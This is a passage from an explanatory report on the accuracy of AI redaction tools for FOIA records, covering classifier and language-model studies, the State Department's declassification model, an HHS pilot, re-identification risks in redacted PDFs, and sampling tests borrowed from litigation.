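| $412 | Marks only with a pattern for prices | May mark | Depends on past contract files | May mark under Exemption 4 | Find out how Corvane treats the price |
| The recommendation | Leaves | Marks only "Corvane" | Marks | Marks | May withhold under Exemption 5 if release would cause foreseeable harm |
| 230 complaints; expiry date | Leaves | May mark the date | Marks | Leaves | Release |

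None of the four columns matches the last one in every row. A tool can combine methods, using patterns to find numbers and a language model to find advice. This makes sense because patterns need less computing power and are more predictable than a language model on text with a regular form.

### The exemption number and the reason

Each mark needs an exemption number before it goes to a reviewer. Software that uses patterns or name recognition takes the exemption number from a prewritten list, so every Social Security number gets "(b)(6)". A classifier trained on one exemption can supply that exemption's number. Neither method involves weighing the circumstances of the particular case, so a code beside a name may mean only that the software recognized a name.

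A language model can write a reason specific to the passage, which is more useful to a reviewer than a generic one but also more likely to mislead. The model generates its explanation one likely word after another, like any other text, so the explanation is not a record of the calculation that led to the recommended redaction. If the software asks for the redaction first and the reason second, the model is justifying an answer it has already given. Asking for the reasoning first lets it influence the answer, but other features of the text can still determine the result.

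Larooij and Graus describe such explanations as "plausible (but not necessarily correct!)", and one of their findings suggests how a plausible explanation could be wrong. The sentences labeled deliberative under every version of their prompts tended to combine a first-person word with a verb of opinion. Real advice often does too, so the pattern doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. But if the analyst had written "I believe the contract expires on September 30", a model might mark the sentence because of "I believe" and then produce a plausible explanation that it reveals predecisional advice, even though the sentence states a fact.

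The Mphasis system uses a smaller model that its developers trained on rules, redactions and explanations written by Claude, a larger model. The smaller model therefore learned to explain redactions from Claude's explanations, and a reviewer still has to compare each explanation it gives with the record and the law.

The marks are provisional. The reviewer can still read the words under each box, accept or reject the mark, change its edges or choose another exemption. The software should remove the accepted passages from the release copy only after this review.

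### Removing the text for good

A PDF file can store the words on a page separately from the shapes drawn over them. If someone covers a sentence with a black rectangle and saves the file, the sentence may still be there, and a reader can copy it and paste it elsewhere. This exposed classified passages in a 2005 military report on the shooting of an Italian officer near Baghdad's airport (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021, *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*).

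*Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two still left the full text under the black box. It also found 6,541 names in US court documents that a reader could recover from under the boxes. Wyatt found the same fault in older Justice Department files. Some news reports in December 2025 confused those files with the ones released that month under the Epstein Files Transparency Act. In the files he sampled from that release, the department had made the black boxes part of the page image, and no text remained beneath them.

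Files also contain data that never appears on the page, such as the author's name, comments, earlier versions and where a photograph was taken. Adhatarao and Lauradoux collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries. In 33 percent of the PDFs, the hidden data included the name of the person who created the file, while only 4 percent showed an author's name on the page. Some agencies had tried to remove hidden data before publishing, but 65 percent of those files still contained sensitive information, often because only the most obvious layer of data had been removed. If the analyst's director had typed a comment beside the recommendation, the comment could remain in the released file after the recommendation was removed.

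The gap left by a deleted word can also help a reader identify the word. Most typefaces give letters different widths, so a gap of a given size fits some names and not others, and the spacing of the remaining letters can narrow the choice further. In typefaces where every letter has the same width, a reader can count the missing characters. Bland and colleagues ran simulations of guessing a surname missing from a document in Calibri, long the default typeface in Microsoft Office. The best guess was right up to 81 percent of the time when the guesser knew how common each surname was, and up to 33 percent of the time otherwise.

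Their results on real documents were less dramatic. They identified 711 vulnerable redactions of names in records released under FOIA, but could narrow only three to a single candidate from a list of about seven million. The danger is greater when the list of candidates is short. A gap that fits hundreds of American surnames may fit the name of only one of the 12 people who worked in an office, and a reader looking for a whistleblower there may well have the staff directory.

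Agencies can reduce this risk by replacing the sensitive words with a neutral placeholder before creating the PDF, or by making every gap the same size. Turning the page into an image removes some of the clues but leaves the approximate width of the gap. Bland and colleagues also suggest blacking out neighboring words or even the whole line, but this is a problem under FOIA because the agency would be withholding words that no exemption covers. Uniform gaps pose a smaller legal problem, because the agency must show how much it deleted unless doing so would harm the interest that the exemption protects.

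Even after a passage is fully deleted, the surrounding text can help someone guess it. Charpentier and Lison built a program that uses a collection of background documents to guess masked passages in biographies, court rulings and invented clinical notes. It recovered up to 80 percent of them and did better with more background documents. The 80 percent figure is an upper limit, because the collection in the most favorable setup included the unmasked originals, which a FOIA requester would not have.

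*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested AI agents that could search the web, which is closer to what a determined reader could use. After the researchers masked names and other entities in a sample of interview transcripts, at least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of them. A short government email should usually be safer, because people reveal a lot about themselves in an interview, but Ostrow's is an exception. Without her name, her number and the island, the email still describes a retired ferry captain who needs oxygen at home, and a reader who knows which island the agency was dealing with could probably find her. The reviewer should also remove her former occupation but can leave in the 19-day delay.

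## How accurate the software is, exemption by exemption

Recall is the share of exempt passages that a redaction tool marks, and precision is the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose a file contains 100 exempt passages, and a tool marks 120 passages, 80 of them correctly. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 67 percent. If staff accepted every mark and added none, the agency would expose 20 exempt passages and withhold 40 passages it should have released.

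A single accuracy figure can hide both mistakes when exempt material is rare. Graham McDonald and colleagues tested classifiers on 3,801 British government documents, of which only 502 contained sensitive material about people or international relations (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020, *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*). A program that marked nothing would classify about 87 percent of the documents correctly but find none of the sensitive ones, a recall of zero.

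### Personal identifiers

Numbers with a regular form, such as Social Security numbers, are the easiest material to find. Baron and Wilczek call the software for them adequate, but they give no recall figure and cite a 2020 article from an e-discovery firm. In a release containing 50,000 Social Security numbers, a tool with 99.9 percent recall would still expose 50 of them.

A vendor's score for finding names doesn't measure how accurately a tool applies Exemption 6, because a tool can find every name and still wrongly mark those of officials such as Helen Brandt for redaction. The score also leaves out indirect identifiers, the details that let Wen and Li's web-searching agents identify interview speakers without their names. To learn whether a tool protects people, an agency has to test both how many names the tool finds and how many people a determined reader can still identify.

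### Deliberations: the early classifiers

To test software on Exemption 5, researchers need to see the redacted text. Baron and colleagues looked for documents that agencies had first redacted under the exemption and later released in full, but couldn't find enough. They instead used Clinton White House files, which are public and contain a lot of advice. The files came from two domestic policy staff, Cynthia Rice and Elena Kagan, who is now a Supreme Court justice. Baron, a lawyer with long experience of FOIA, labeled about 2,700 paragraphs according to whether the deliberative process privilege would cover them.

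A keyword search for 12 words that Baron chose, including "recommendation", "candid" and "proposal", found only 32 percent of the exempt paragraphs in Kagan's files, and about half of the paragraphs it marked were not exempt. Classifiers trained on part of Kagan's files and tested on the rest did much better. One of them, which adds up a weight for each word, found 80 percent of the exempt paragraphs, and 63 percent of the paragraphs it marked were exempt. The best result came from a batch of 447 paragraphs that two lawyers had labeled and then discussed until they agreed. Another classifier found 87 percent of the exempt paragraphs in that batch, and 80 percent of those it marked were exempt.

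The classifiers scored lower when they were tested on a different official's papers. The classifier that did best on Rice's files after training on Kagan's still found 83 percent of the exempt paragraphs, but only 44 percent of the paragraphs it marked were exempt. Even those scores were helped by headers and signature blocks, which no reviewer would consider withholding as deliberative. Baron and colleagues repeated some of the tests without them and found that, when the official or the reviewer differed between training and testing, no classifier got a better combined score for recall and precision than marking every paragraph would.

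The words that one classifier relied on help explain the drop. "Option", "idea" and "think" sensibly pushed a paragraph toward exempt, but so did "vouchers" and "accreditation", while "radiation" and "prisoner" pushed the other way. Those last four words reflect subjects that happened to come up in Kagan's files and have nothing to do with whether a paragraph gives advice. An agency that trained a classifier on its water office's records could expect similar trouble when using it on the pesticide office's records.

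The classifiers also made mistakes that no employee would. Baron and colleagues added 286 paragraphs from documents that the privilege doesn't cover because they didn't originate inside the executive branch. A reviewer can tell at a glance that a newspaper article attached to an email isn't covered. The classifiers were given one paragraph at a time, without knowing what kind of document it came from, and their scores fell.

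### Deliberations: language models

In 2023 Karl Branting and colleagues, including Baron, relabeled these files sentence by sentence, counting a sentence as deliberative only if it would be deliberative in any context. They tested older classifiers and BERT, an early language model that needs training on labeled examples. Larooij and Graus tested two newer models that need no such training, the small Qwen3.5 9B and Google's low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 4,502 of the sentences, 1,291 of them deliberative.

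The table gives some of the results. The last two columns convert the scores into approximate numbers of sentences.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weighting classifier (Branting) | 72% | 62% | 360 | 570 |
| BERT (Branting) | 71% | 73% | 370 | 340 |
| Qwen, simple question | 46% | 71% | 700 | 240 |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% | 260 | 870 |
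| Qwen, majority vote of up to three answers | 40% | 77% | 770 | 160 |
| Gemini, simple question | 81% | 55% | 250 | 840 |

With its best prompt, Qwen correctly marked a little over 100 more deliberative sentences than BERT, but it also wrongly marked more than 500 more. Larooij and Graus count this as an improvement because they consider a missed redaction worse than an unnecessary one. A requester would probably disagree, because Qwen marked about 27 percent of the sentences that were not deliberative, and a reviewer would have to reject each of those marks for the public to see the text.

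The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. Branting and colleagues trained their programs on nine tenths of the sentences and tested them on the remaining tenth, without keeping sentences from the same document together. A program could therefore be trained on one sentence of a memo and tested on the next. The language models did not have this advantage, although the files and labels are public and may have been in their training data.

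On the batch where the older programs did worst, they found 42 to 60 percent of the deliberative sentences. The language models with the best prompt found roughly 75 to 83 percent, with about the same precision, which is the study's strongest sign of progress. In 2023, Baron and other colleagues had tried GPT-3.5 on the deliberative process privilege and found it no better than traditional classifiers.

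Precision would probably be worse on an ordinary agency file. Baron chose most of the test documents because they contained a lot of advice, and 29 percent of the sentences in the test were deliberative. Branting's team and Larooij and Graus both left out a batch in which only 8 percent of sentences were deliberative, because it was so unbalanced. If Qwen marked deliberative and other sentences in that batch at the same rates as in the test, only about one in five of the sentences it marked would be deliberative. A FOIA office with many routine emails and little policy advice would probably get precision closer to that than to the 54 percent in the table.

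Having one model check another did not solve the problem. In one arrangement, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer, and a third settled any disagreement. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which the third copy chose the second copy's answer. These changes removed 611 wrong marks and 476 right ones, and added 129 right marks and 322 wrong ones. Slightly less than half of the changes were correct.

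Neither model was among the strongest available in 2026, and better ones may well score higher. But the labels don't account for most of what a lawyer would ask about the document. A sentence like "The second option is cheaper" might be deliberative in a memo to a director and public in a press release. A test of isolated sentences can't show whether a model would treat the two differently.

### How often reviewers disagree

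All these scores treat someone's labels as the right answers. When Baron and a second FOIA lawyer independently labeled the same 447 paragraphs, they disagreed on 75, or about one in six. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In 69 of the 75 cases where they disagreed, the second lawyer considered the paragraph exempt and Baron did not. If Baron were a redaction tool scored against the second lawyer's labels, he would have a recall of 70 percent and a precision of 96 percent. A classifier trained on some of the second lawyer's decisions predicted the rest about as well as Baron's labels did.

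Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points and prepared answers for officials' public appearances. The law on whether agencies could withhold these was unsettled. In 2018 one federal trial judge in Washington reasoned that an employee who drafts talking points has to know that the advice will stay private, even if the speaker follows the script. Another judge there rejected that argument the same year because it would put many important public statements beyond FOIA's reach. No standard for judging a tool's accuracy on talking points would satisfy both judges.

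The two lawyers agreed on every paragraph after talking it over. Baron changed 58 paragraphs from release to withhold and two from withhold to release. The agreed labels therefore favor withholding more than his first labels did, and a lawyer who represents requesters might have insisted on release.

This disagreement makes high scores hard to interpret. If a vendor reports 98 percent agreement on deliberative material, it probably compared the tool with a single reviewer, perhaps the one whose decisions the tool was trained on, or used a test with many easy passages. An agency should find out how often two of its own reviewers agree on the same documents. Without that number, it can't tell whether a tool with 80 percent recall performs worse than its reviewers or about as well.

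### Classified records

The State Department has tried its software on far more records than these studies used, but for a different decision, whether a record should stay classified. An executive order declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. The department trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables (messages between Washington and its posts abroad) from 1995 and 1996. It then compared the model's decisions about cables from 1997 with those people had made.

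Federal News Network reported that the State Department's model was 97 percent as accurate as humans. Eric Stein, the official responsible, said in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* that it matched human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time on more than 78,000 cables. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review program, gave a more useful breakdown in a 2023 article for the American Historical Association. The model's decisions to declassify a cable were correct 99.29 percent of the time, and its decisions to keep one classified were correct 81.43 percent of the time. Charlston describes the model as overprotective by design.

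The department next used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. At first the model reached no decision on 47,218 (39 percent) and left these to people. Reviewers checked all of its decisions to keep cables classified and a sample of its decisions to declassify. Data scientists then retrained the model on the results, which cut the undecided share to 8 percent. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reported how often the reviewers agreed with the model before and after the retraining.

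| Check | Model's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| Before retraining | Keep classified | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| After retraining | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| After retraining | Keep classified | 405 | 58.1% |

The department eventually declassified its own information in 98 percent of the 1998 cables. A program that declassified every cable without analyzing any of them would therefore have agreed with the final decisions 98 percent of the time. If the 1997 cables were similar, an overall match of 97 percent is almost no evidence of whether the model can recognize a secret.

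The 99.5 percent figure is more informative, but the model seems to have missed a larger share of sensitive cables than the figure implies. The department accepted the model's decision to declassify about 97,000 cables. If reviewers would have disagreed with half a percent of those decisions, the department declassified nearly 500 cables that a person would have held back, while keeping only about 2,400 classified in total. This is a rough estimate from a small number of disagreements, and many of the 500 might be borderline.

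Agreement with past reviewers shows that the software can reproduce their decisions with less human work. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reported that people had 80 percent less material to review. As with any classifier trained on old decisions, agreement doesn't show that those decisions were correct.

Disagreement between the model and reviewers can also mislead, because the reviewers may be wrong. After the 58.1 percent result, the department concluded that its reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, so the model had apparently followed the guidance more closely than they had. The department reports that reinforcing the policy with the reviewers solved the problem.

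Scores can also be misleadingly high when the test documents contain markings that reveal how they were classified. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) examined this problem using leaked American cables, which often contain classification codes and distribution notices. A program can learn to spot these markings instead of the sensitive content, so it does very well in testing but fails on documents without them. Earlier studies of the same cables generally didn't explain whether the markings had been removed.

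The problem matters most for research that predicts whether officials originally classified a document. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) did early work of this kind on nearly a million cables from the 1970s, and found that cables about international negotiations and military operations were more likely to be classified. History Lab (2025), a project that studies declassified records, reports 93 percent accuracy at predicting classification. The problem affects the State Department's model less, because every cable it assessed was originally classified. But a FOIA office could easily repeat the mistake by training a tool on old memos stamped "deliberative" and then using it on unstamped emails.

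The cable model's success does not carry over well to redaction. Cables have a uniform format, and the model makes a single decision about each whole cable. Stehle and colleagues note that cables rarely need redaction. They call automated FOIA review "a highly specialized task", and their own FOIA work focused on finding similar requests and records the department had already released.

In June 2024 the State Department said the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and described it as fully deployed. The department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) still called it a pilot. The report said the pilot had moved on to cables from 1999 and the department was exploring using the model on other records. Outside scrutiny has since become harder. The department had regularly briefed its historical advisory committee on its declassification methods, but the committee canceled its September and December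 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

### Business secrets and law enforcement records

Researchers have not focused on the exemptions that agencies use most. The most detailed tests here concern Exemption 5, which agencies cite far less often than Exemption 7, the exemption for law enforcement records. None of the tests gives a score for Exemption 7 or for Exemption 4, which covers business secrets. In 2020, Baron and colleagues listed both as subjects for future work. Six years later, Baron and Wilczek still say that achieving a high success rate on Exemptions 4 through 7 is the more difficult challenge, except where the exempt information is a number.

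Some parts of Exemption 7 should be about as hard for the software as Exemption 6. Finding a witness's name in an investigative file is much like finding a patient's name in a medical one, so results on names probably carry over. Exemption 7(E), which covers investigative techniques, is different because a description of how agents track a phone, for example, may be sensitive in one file and common knowledge in another, depending on what has come out in court or in the press. A test of 7(E) would need labels from reviewers who knew what was already public when they made each decision.

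A fair test for Exemption 4 would also need outside information from the companies. An agency already has some of it, because companies often explain in writing which parts of a record they want withheld and why. The agency could test a model with and without those letters and compare the results. Unlike the Clinton files, though, a realistic collection of trade secrets could hardly be put online for other researchers to check. McDonald's team likewise could not share its British documents because they were sensitive.

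Until an agency has results for each exemption, it has little reason to assume that a tool's score on one holds for another. A vendor could advertise a single average score for a tool that is excellent at identifying Social Security numbers, mediocre at identifying advice and untested on investigative techniques.

### Foreseeable harm

Even a perfect score on the Clinton files would not show that a tool can apply the foreseeable harm standard, because Baron and colleagues deliberately left that standard out of their labels. They also treated final documents as drafts to keep the task manageable. A tool that matched every label could still withhold paragraphs that the law requires an agency to release.

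In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*, the D.C. Circuit upheld only part of the bureau's withholding. According to Baron and Wilczek, the FBI lost on at least some predecisional and deliberative documents because its claims of foreseeable harm were not specific enough to the documents and their context. A classifier trained to find deliberative text could correctly mark all the deliberative documents without identifying which ones the bureau had to release.

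Baron and Wilczek are optimistic about AI in FOIA work. They imagine a software agent that would guide each request from filing to appeal, searching for records, redacting them and explaining its decisions to the requester. They consider judging foreseeable harm one of the more difficult obstacles, because the software would need to know enough about the world outside the document. They concede that this "may be a bridge too far" for today's AI, but think it could become possible sooner than people expect.

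Part of the obstacle is that the software lacks facts. With access to the right systems, it could look up some of them, such as whether the agency has already published the complaints about Corvane. Researchers could test this by giving a model the case file along with the document and checking whether its answers improve.

The prediction of harm is harder to test. An agency that withholds the analyst's recommendation is claiming that release would make its staff less frank in future. Nobody can know how frank they would have been if the agency had decided differently, so there is no correct answer against which to check predictions by software or people. A test could use judges' rulings instead, but judges rule on the agency's explanation, so a model that writes persuasive explanations might do well without predicting harm any better than the FBI did.

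## Testing a tool before relying on it

Published scores for how well AI identifies deliberative material come mostly from tests on White House policy files of the 1990s, so an agency that handles inspection reports or patient complaints needs results from its own records. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall proposes testing whether each use of AI serves FOIA's core values, for instance by measuring whether a search tool shortens response times. An agency testing a redaction tool has to count both the exempt passages the tool misses and the public passages it wrongly marks for redaction.

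### How to run the test

The agency starts by drawing a random sample of pages from recent requests, including pages with no redactions. It should not take the first few hundred pages in a file or let the supplier choose them. It should also leave out pages used to train the tool or write its instructions, since the tool may do unusually well on those.

Two experienced employees then each redact every page independently. They have the case file but can't see the tool's output, because its marks might lead them to accept a doubtful redaction or overlook a name it missed. They apply the whole law, including the foreseeable harm standard, and note an exemption for each passage they would withhold.

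Next they resolve their disagreements. This step can bias the results toward withholding, as it did when Baron and a second lawyer reconciled their labels. A third person who has argued for release in past appeals could help correct for that. The agency should also keep a list of the disputed passages and score the tool with and without them, because marking a paragraph that two lawyers disagreed on is a less serious error than marking a contract's expiry date.

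Finally, staff run the tool on the same pages, with the settings they intend to use, and compare its marks with the agreed redactions. They need a rule for partial matches. If the tool blacks out the whole sentence in which Maria Ostrow complains about her oxygen machine, it has correctly hidden her name but needlessly hidden the 19-day delay, so the sentence should count once as a correct redaction and once as a needless one. Staff should also count how many people the tool leaves exposed, because a tool that removes Ostrow's name from 49 pages and leaves it on the fiftieth has caught 98 percent of the mentions but still identified her.

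Here are invented results for a sample of 400 pages:

| Exemption | Passages staff would withhold | Missed by the tool | Marked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (privacy) | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 300 |
| 5 (advice) | 120 | 30 (25%) | 90 |
| 4 (business information) | 15 | 6 (40%) | 10 |
| Total | 2,135 | 56 (2.6%) | 400 |

Despite the low overall miss rate, this tool misses a quarter of the advice, and half of its marks under Exemption 5 are wrong. With only 15 passages, the true miss rate for Exemption 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent, which is too wide a range to use. The agency could get a better figure by drawing extra pages from its contract files, as long as it gives those pages less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

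The agency should also have other employees redact the same pages under ordinary working conditions and score their work the same way. If they miss 4 percent of the exempt passages, a tool that misses 2.6 percent may be an improvement.

### Why checking the redactions is not enough

Checking only a sample of the tool's marks would take less work and would show how often the tool redacts needlessly. But a missed passage has no mark, so someone has to read the unmarked text to find it. Suppose the tool marks Ostrow's name and Social Security number but leaves "a retired ferry captain on Tern Island". An employee who checks only the two marks will find both correct and give the tool a perfect score, although readers could still identify her from the released page.

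The same limit applies to HHS's assurance that analysts review and approve all of its pilot system's suggestions. An analyst could do that without reading any sentence the system left unmarked. HHS staff did read some pages in full, since the department reports what they found there, but it doesn't say how many.

### What HHS reported about its pilot

The pilot belongs to the Office of the Secretary. In its latest annual report on FOIA, HHS says the system is based on a large language model. The aim is to assess how effectively AI can decide which records answer a request and which exemptions apply. HHS promises that qualified FOIA professionals will test and review all AI outputs. It expects the pilot to shorten response times "if successful", but doesn't define success.

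The pilot overview from November 2026 gives figures for two large tests. In one, the system processed 1,102 documents (13,089 pages) in 8 hours and 4 minutes and made 148,813 redactions. In the other, it processed 13,456 documents (44,811 pages) in 19 hours and 16 minutes, but HHS does not report the number of redactions. The documents averaged 12 pages in the first test and just over 3 in the second, so the two sets may have held different kinds of records.

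These speeds are impressive, but they cover only the software's work, and HHS doesn't give the hours that analysts spent checking the results. It also gives no figure for how long people would have taken to review the first set themselves, saying only that they would have needed "voluminous reviewer-days".

The department's main accuracy figure is an error rate below 5 percent, but the department does not define an error. In the first test, 5 percent could mean about 7,440 redactions, 654 pages or 55 documents. If 5 percent of pages contained an error, 95 percent would be entirely right, whereas if 5 percent of individual redactions were wrong and the errors fell at random, only about 57 percent of pages with 11 redactions would be.

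It's also unclear which kind of error HHS counted. If its staff checked a sample of redactions and found fewer than 5 percent of them wrong, the figure doesn't count information the system failed to redact. HHS reports separately that staff found no missed identifiers on the pages they checked. If the error rate covers those same pages, the errors must have been of other kinds, such as needless redactions, wrong exemption numbers or missed business information. HHS gives no figure for needless redactions, so a requester can't tell how much public information the system would have hidden.

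HHS could answer most of these questions without releasing sensitive text. It would need to publish how it defines an error, how many pages staff read in full, how they chose those pages, and how many redactions were missed and how many were needless under each exemption.

Those numbers will matter more if HHS uses the system, as it plans to, to publish records that nobody has requested. On November 24, HHS (2026) launched a searchable website of tens of thousands of government records. If the system missed a patient's name in a record published there, anyone could find it. A needless redaction might go unchallenged, because no requester would be waiting for the record.

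The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) is building a separate pilot for Exemptions 4, 6 and 7(C). According to HHS, CMS planned to begin usability testing with analysts in early fiscal 2026. Usability tests normally show whether people can work with the software, so CMS would also need to test its accuracy. Accuracy results for Exemption 4 would be especially useful, given the lack of published scores.

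### How much a clean sample can prove

Suppose HHS staff had read 300 randomly chosen pages and found no misses. When *n* random checks find no failures, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 300 pages, that limit is 1 percent, or about 131 of the 13,089 pages.

If a share *p* of all pages contain a miss, a random page has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, and *n* random pages have a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of all being clean. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the rule, roughly 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, that is 1 percent, so if more than about 1 percent of the pages had misses, fewer than one in 20 such samples would come up clean. The 131 pages are an upper limit, and the real number could be zero.

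If staff check a sample of 30 pages and find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, or some 1,300 pages in the HHS test. With a sample of 3,000 pages, that limit falls to 0.1 percent, or about 13 pages. To be 95 percent confident that no page contained a miss, staff would have to read 95 percent of the pages, which defeats the purpose of sampling. An agency therefore has to decide what miss rate it can tolerate before it chooses a sample size, and that rate should be much lower for a file on informants than for one on office leases.

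The rule also assumes that the people reading the pages catch every miss. If they catch only 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a miss rate as high as about 1.25 percent, or 164 pages. And the pages have to come from all over the collection. A tool that can't read a faint scanned report may fail on all 12 of the report's pages, so an agency learns much less from 300 pages in 25 documents than from 300 pages in 300 documents.

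### What lawyers do in civil suits

Lawyers have faced a similar problem for years with technology-assisted review, software that helps them find the relevant documents each side in a lawsuit has to hand over. Baron and Wilczek point to the increasingly sophisticated sampling methods lawyers use to check this software, and think agencies could use the software much more in their FOIA searches.

The usual way to look for misses is to sample the documents that the search left out, which lawyers call the null set. The share of those documents that are relevant is the elusion rate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered this kind of sampling in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug for infant seizures. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, but the drug company offered only to discuss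 further searches if the plaintiffs had reason to believe that something was missing. The judge sided with the plaintiffs, reasoning that every search misses some relevant documents and that a random sample can show how many. He stressed that the law does not expect perfection, and noted that the company had produced no evidence that sampling would be expensive.

The plaintiffs asked for a confidence level of 95 percent and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents from a large collection. A margin of 5 points would require only about 385. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, Kelly Twigger explains that the sample size grows with the square of the precision, so tightening the margin from 5 points to 2 means reviewing about six times as many documents.

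*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) set out a fuller test that would suit an agency well. A party that used software had to sample 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded unread. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. A party that had relied on people alone had to run a test of the same size. If the samples showed that the review had missed a substantial number of important documents, the party had to continue the review and repeat the test as needed.

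The parties used these samples to estimate the review's recall. The same arithmetic would work for the HHS pilot. Suppose staff checked 500 random redactions and found 475 correct. That would imply about 141,400 correct redactions in the whole set and 7,400 needless ones. Suppose they also read 500 random pages in full and found 25 missed passages. That would imply about 650 misses in the whole set. Estimated recall would be 141,400 divided by 142,050, or 99.5 percent.

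In the chicken case, Gilbert treated recall of about 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, although the importance of the missed documents also mattered. A tool that found only 75 percent of patients' names would be useless for a public release, and even at 99.5 percent, 650 missed passages could expose hundreds of patients. Agencies can use the sampling method from litigation, but they need to set a higher recall threshold.

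Errors are also easier to repair in litigation than in a FOIA release. A party that misses a relevant document can hand it over later. If a party hands over a privileged document by mistake, it may be able to keep the privilege, as the two sides agreed in James v. Cerebras, a 2026 case described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). A witness whose name is mistakenly left in a FOIA release has no such protection once people have downloaded the file.

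The other side in a lawsuit can also help check the work. In the chicken case, the opposing party received a table of the 3,000 judgments and copies of the relevant, non-privileged documents that the sample had turned up for the first time. But an agency can't show a requester the redacted text to find out whether the redactions were needless. It matters a great deal who writes the agency's answer key, because the requester has to trust it.

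Redaction also involves many more decisions per document. A relevance review makes one decision about an email, while a redaction tool may mark a dozen passages in it and leave 40 sentences alone. Most of those sentences are not exempt, so the share that the tool should have marked can look tiny even if it missed much of the exempt material. A low elusion rate can mislead in litigation too. If a search finds 6,000 relevant documents and excludes 200,000 others, an elusion rate of 3 percent means it missed another 6,000, or half of the relevant documents.

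The Cerebras agreement comes closest to covering redaction. Authors are suing Cerebras over the books it allegedly used to train its language models, and both sides agreed to rules for using AI to review documents. According to Twigger, the rules cover "predictive redaction systems" and require people to confirm every privilege decision. A party must also report recall, precision and elusion, and take corrective measures if elusion exceeds 3 percent. Twigger, who has practiced law for about 30 years, would never have agreed to so much disclosure and notes that no federal rule required it.

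Courts are less demanding without such an agreement. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, decided in July 2026, subscribers asked for the error rate and elusion estimates of an AI tool that LinkedIn was using to pick out relevant documents. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the judge refused because the subscribers had cited only the size of the collection, some 204,444 documents, and no specific deficiency. LinkedIn had said that people were checking samples of the tool's decisions.

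Judges do order tests when they see a concrete problem. In FTC v. Uber, also in July, the government challenged the rate at which Uber's older review software was finding relevant documents, and the court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the documents labeled irrelevant in the software's training set, according to DISCO, a legal software company. In O2COOL v. Deal Genius (2023, reproduced by FindLaw), the court required a company to redo part of its search and then test a sample of the documents its search terms had not returned. A FOIA requester would find it harder to identify a concrete problem, because a needless redaction covers the text that would show it was needless.

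### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the tool, the instructions and the kind of record tested, and to the law at the time. If any of these changes, the agency should test again, though it can often reuse much of the earlier work.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may treat the same passage differently | Run it on the pages staff have already redacted |
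| New type of record | Classifiers trained on one official's files did worse on another's | Draw a new sample and have two people redact it |
| Changed instructions | A new prompt can raise recall but lower precision | Run the tool again, including on pages nobody used when rewriting the instructions |
| New court ruling | Different passages may now be exempt | Correct the agreed redactions, then run the tool again |

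An agency can easily overlook a new version, because a supplier can update a model on its own servers without the agency doing anything. In the Cerebras case, each side has to disclose the version of every model it uses and report any change to its prompts within three business days. Twigger observes that some AI tools show users a relaunch notice almost every day, and suspects that lawyers would have to document each update. Rerunning a test on pages that staff have already redacted takes little human time, so an agency could do this after every update and investigate only the passages where the result had changed.

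The agency should not share the test pages with the supplier. If the supplier adjusts the tool until it scores well on them, the score will no longer predict how well the tool will perform on other records. Adding some new pages to each test guards against this and picks up gradual changes in what the agency's staff write about.

A court ruling can make the answer key used to test a tool out of date. If the D.C. Circuit settled the dispute over talking points by requiring agencies to release them, a tool that kept marking them for redaction would be over-redacting, but those redactions would still be correct under the old key.

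## Setting how readily the tool redacts, and whether it will mean more secrecy

An agency that has tested a tool still has to choose a cut-off, the probability of exemption above which the tool recommends a redaction. A lower cut-off protects more witnesses and patients but hides more text that the public has a right to read.

### Choosing a cut-off

The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is exempt, C(over) the cost of a needless redaction and C(under) the cost of a wrongful release. Redacting the passage is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(over). Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × C(under). Redacting is the cheaper choice when

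*p* > C(over) / (C(over) + C(under))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful redaction, the cut-off falls to 1/20, or 0.05.

Here is an invented file of 10,000 passages, which the tool has sorted into three groups:

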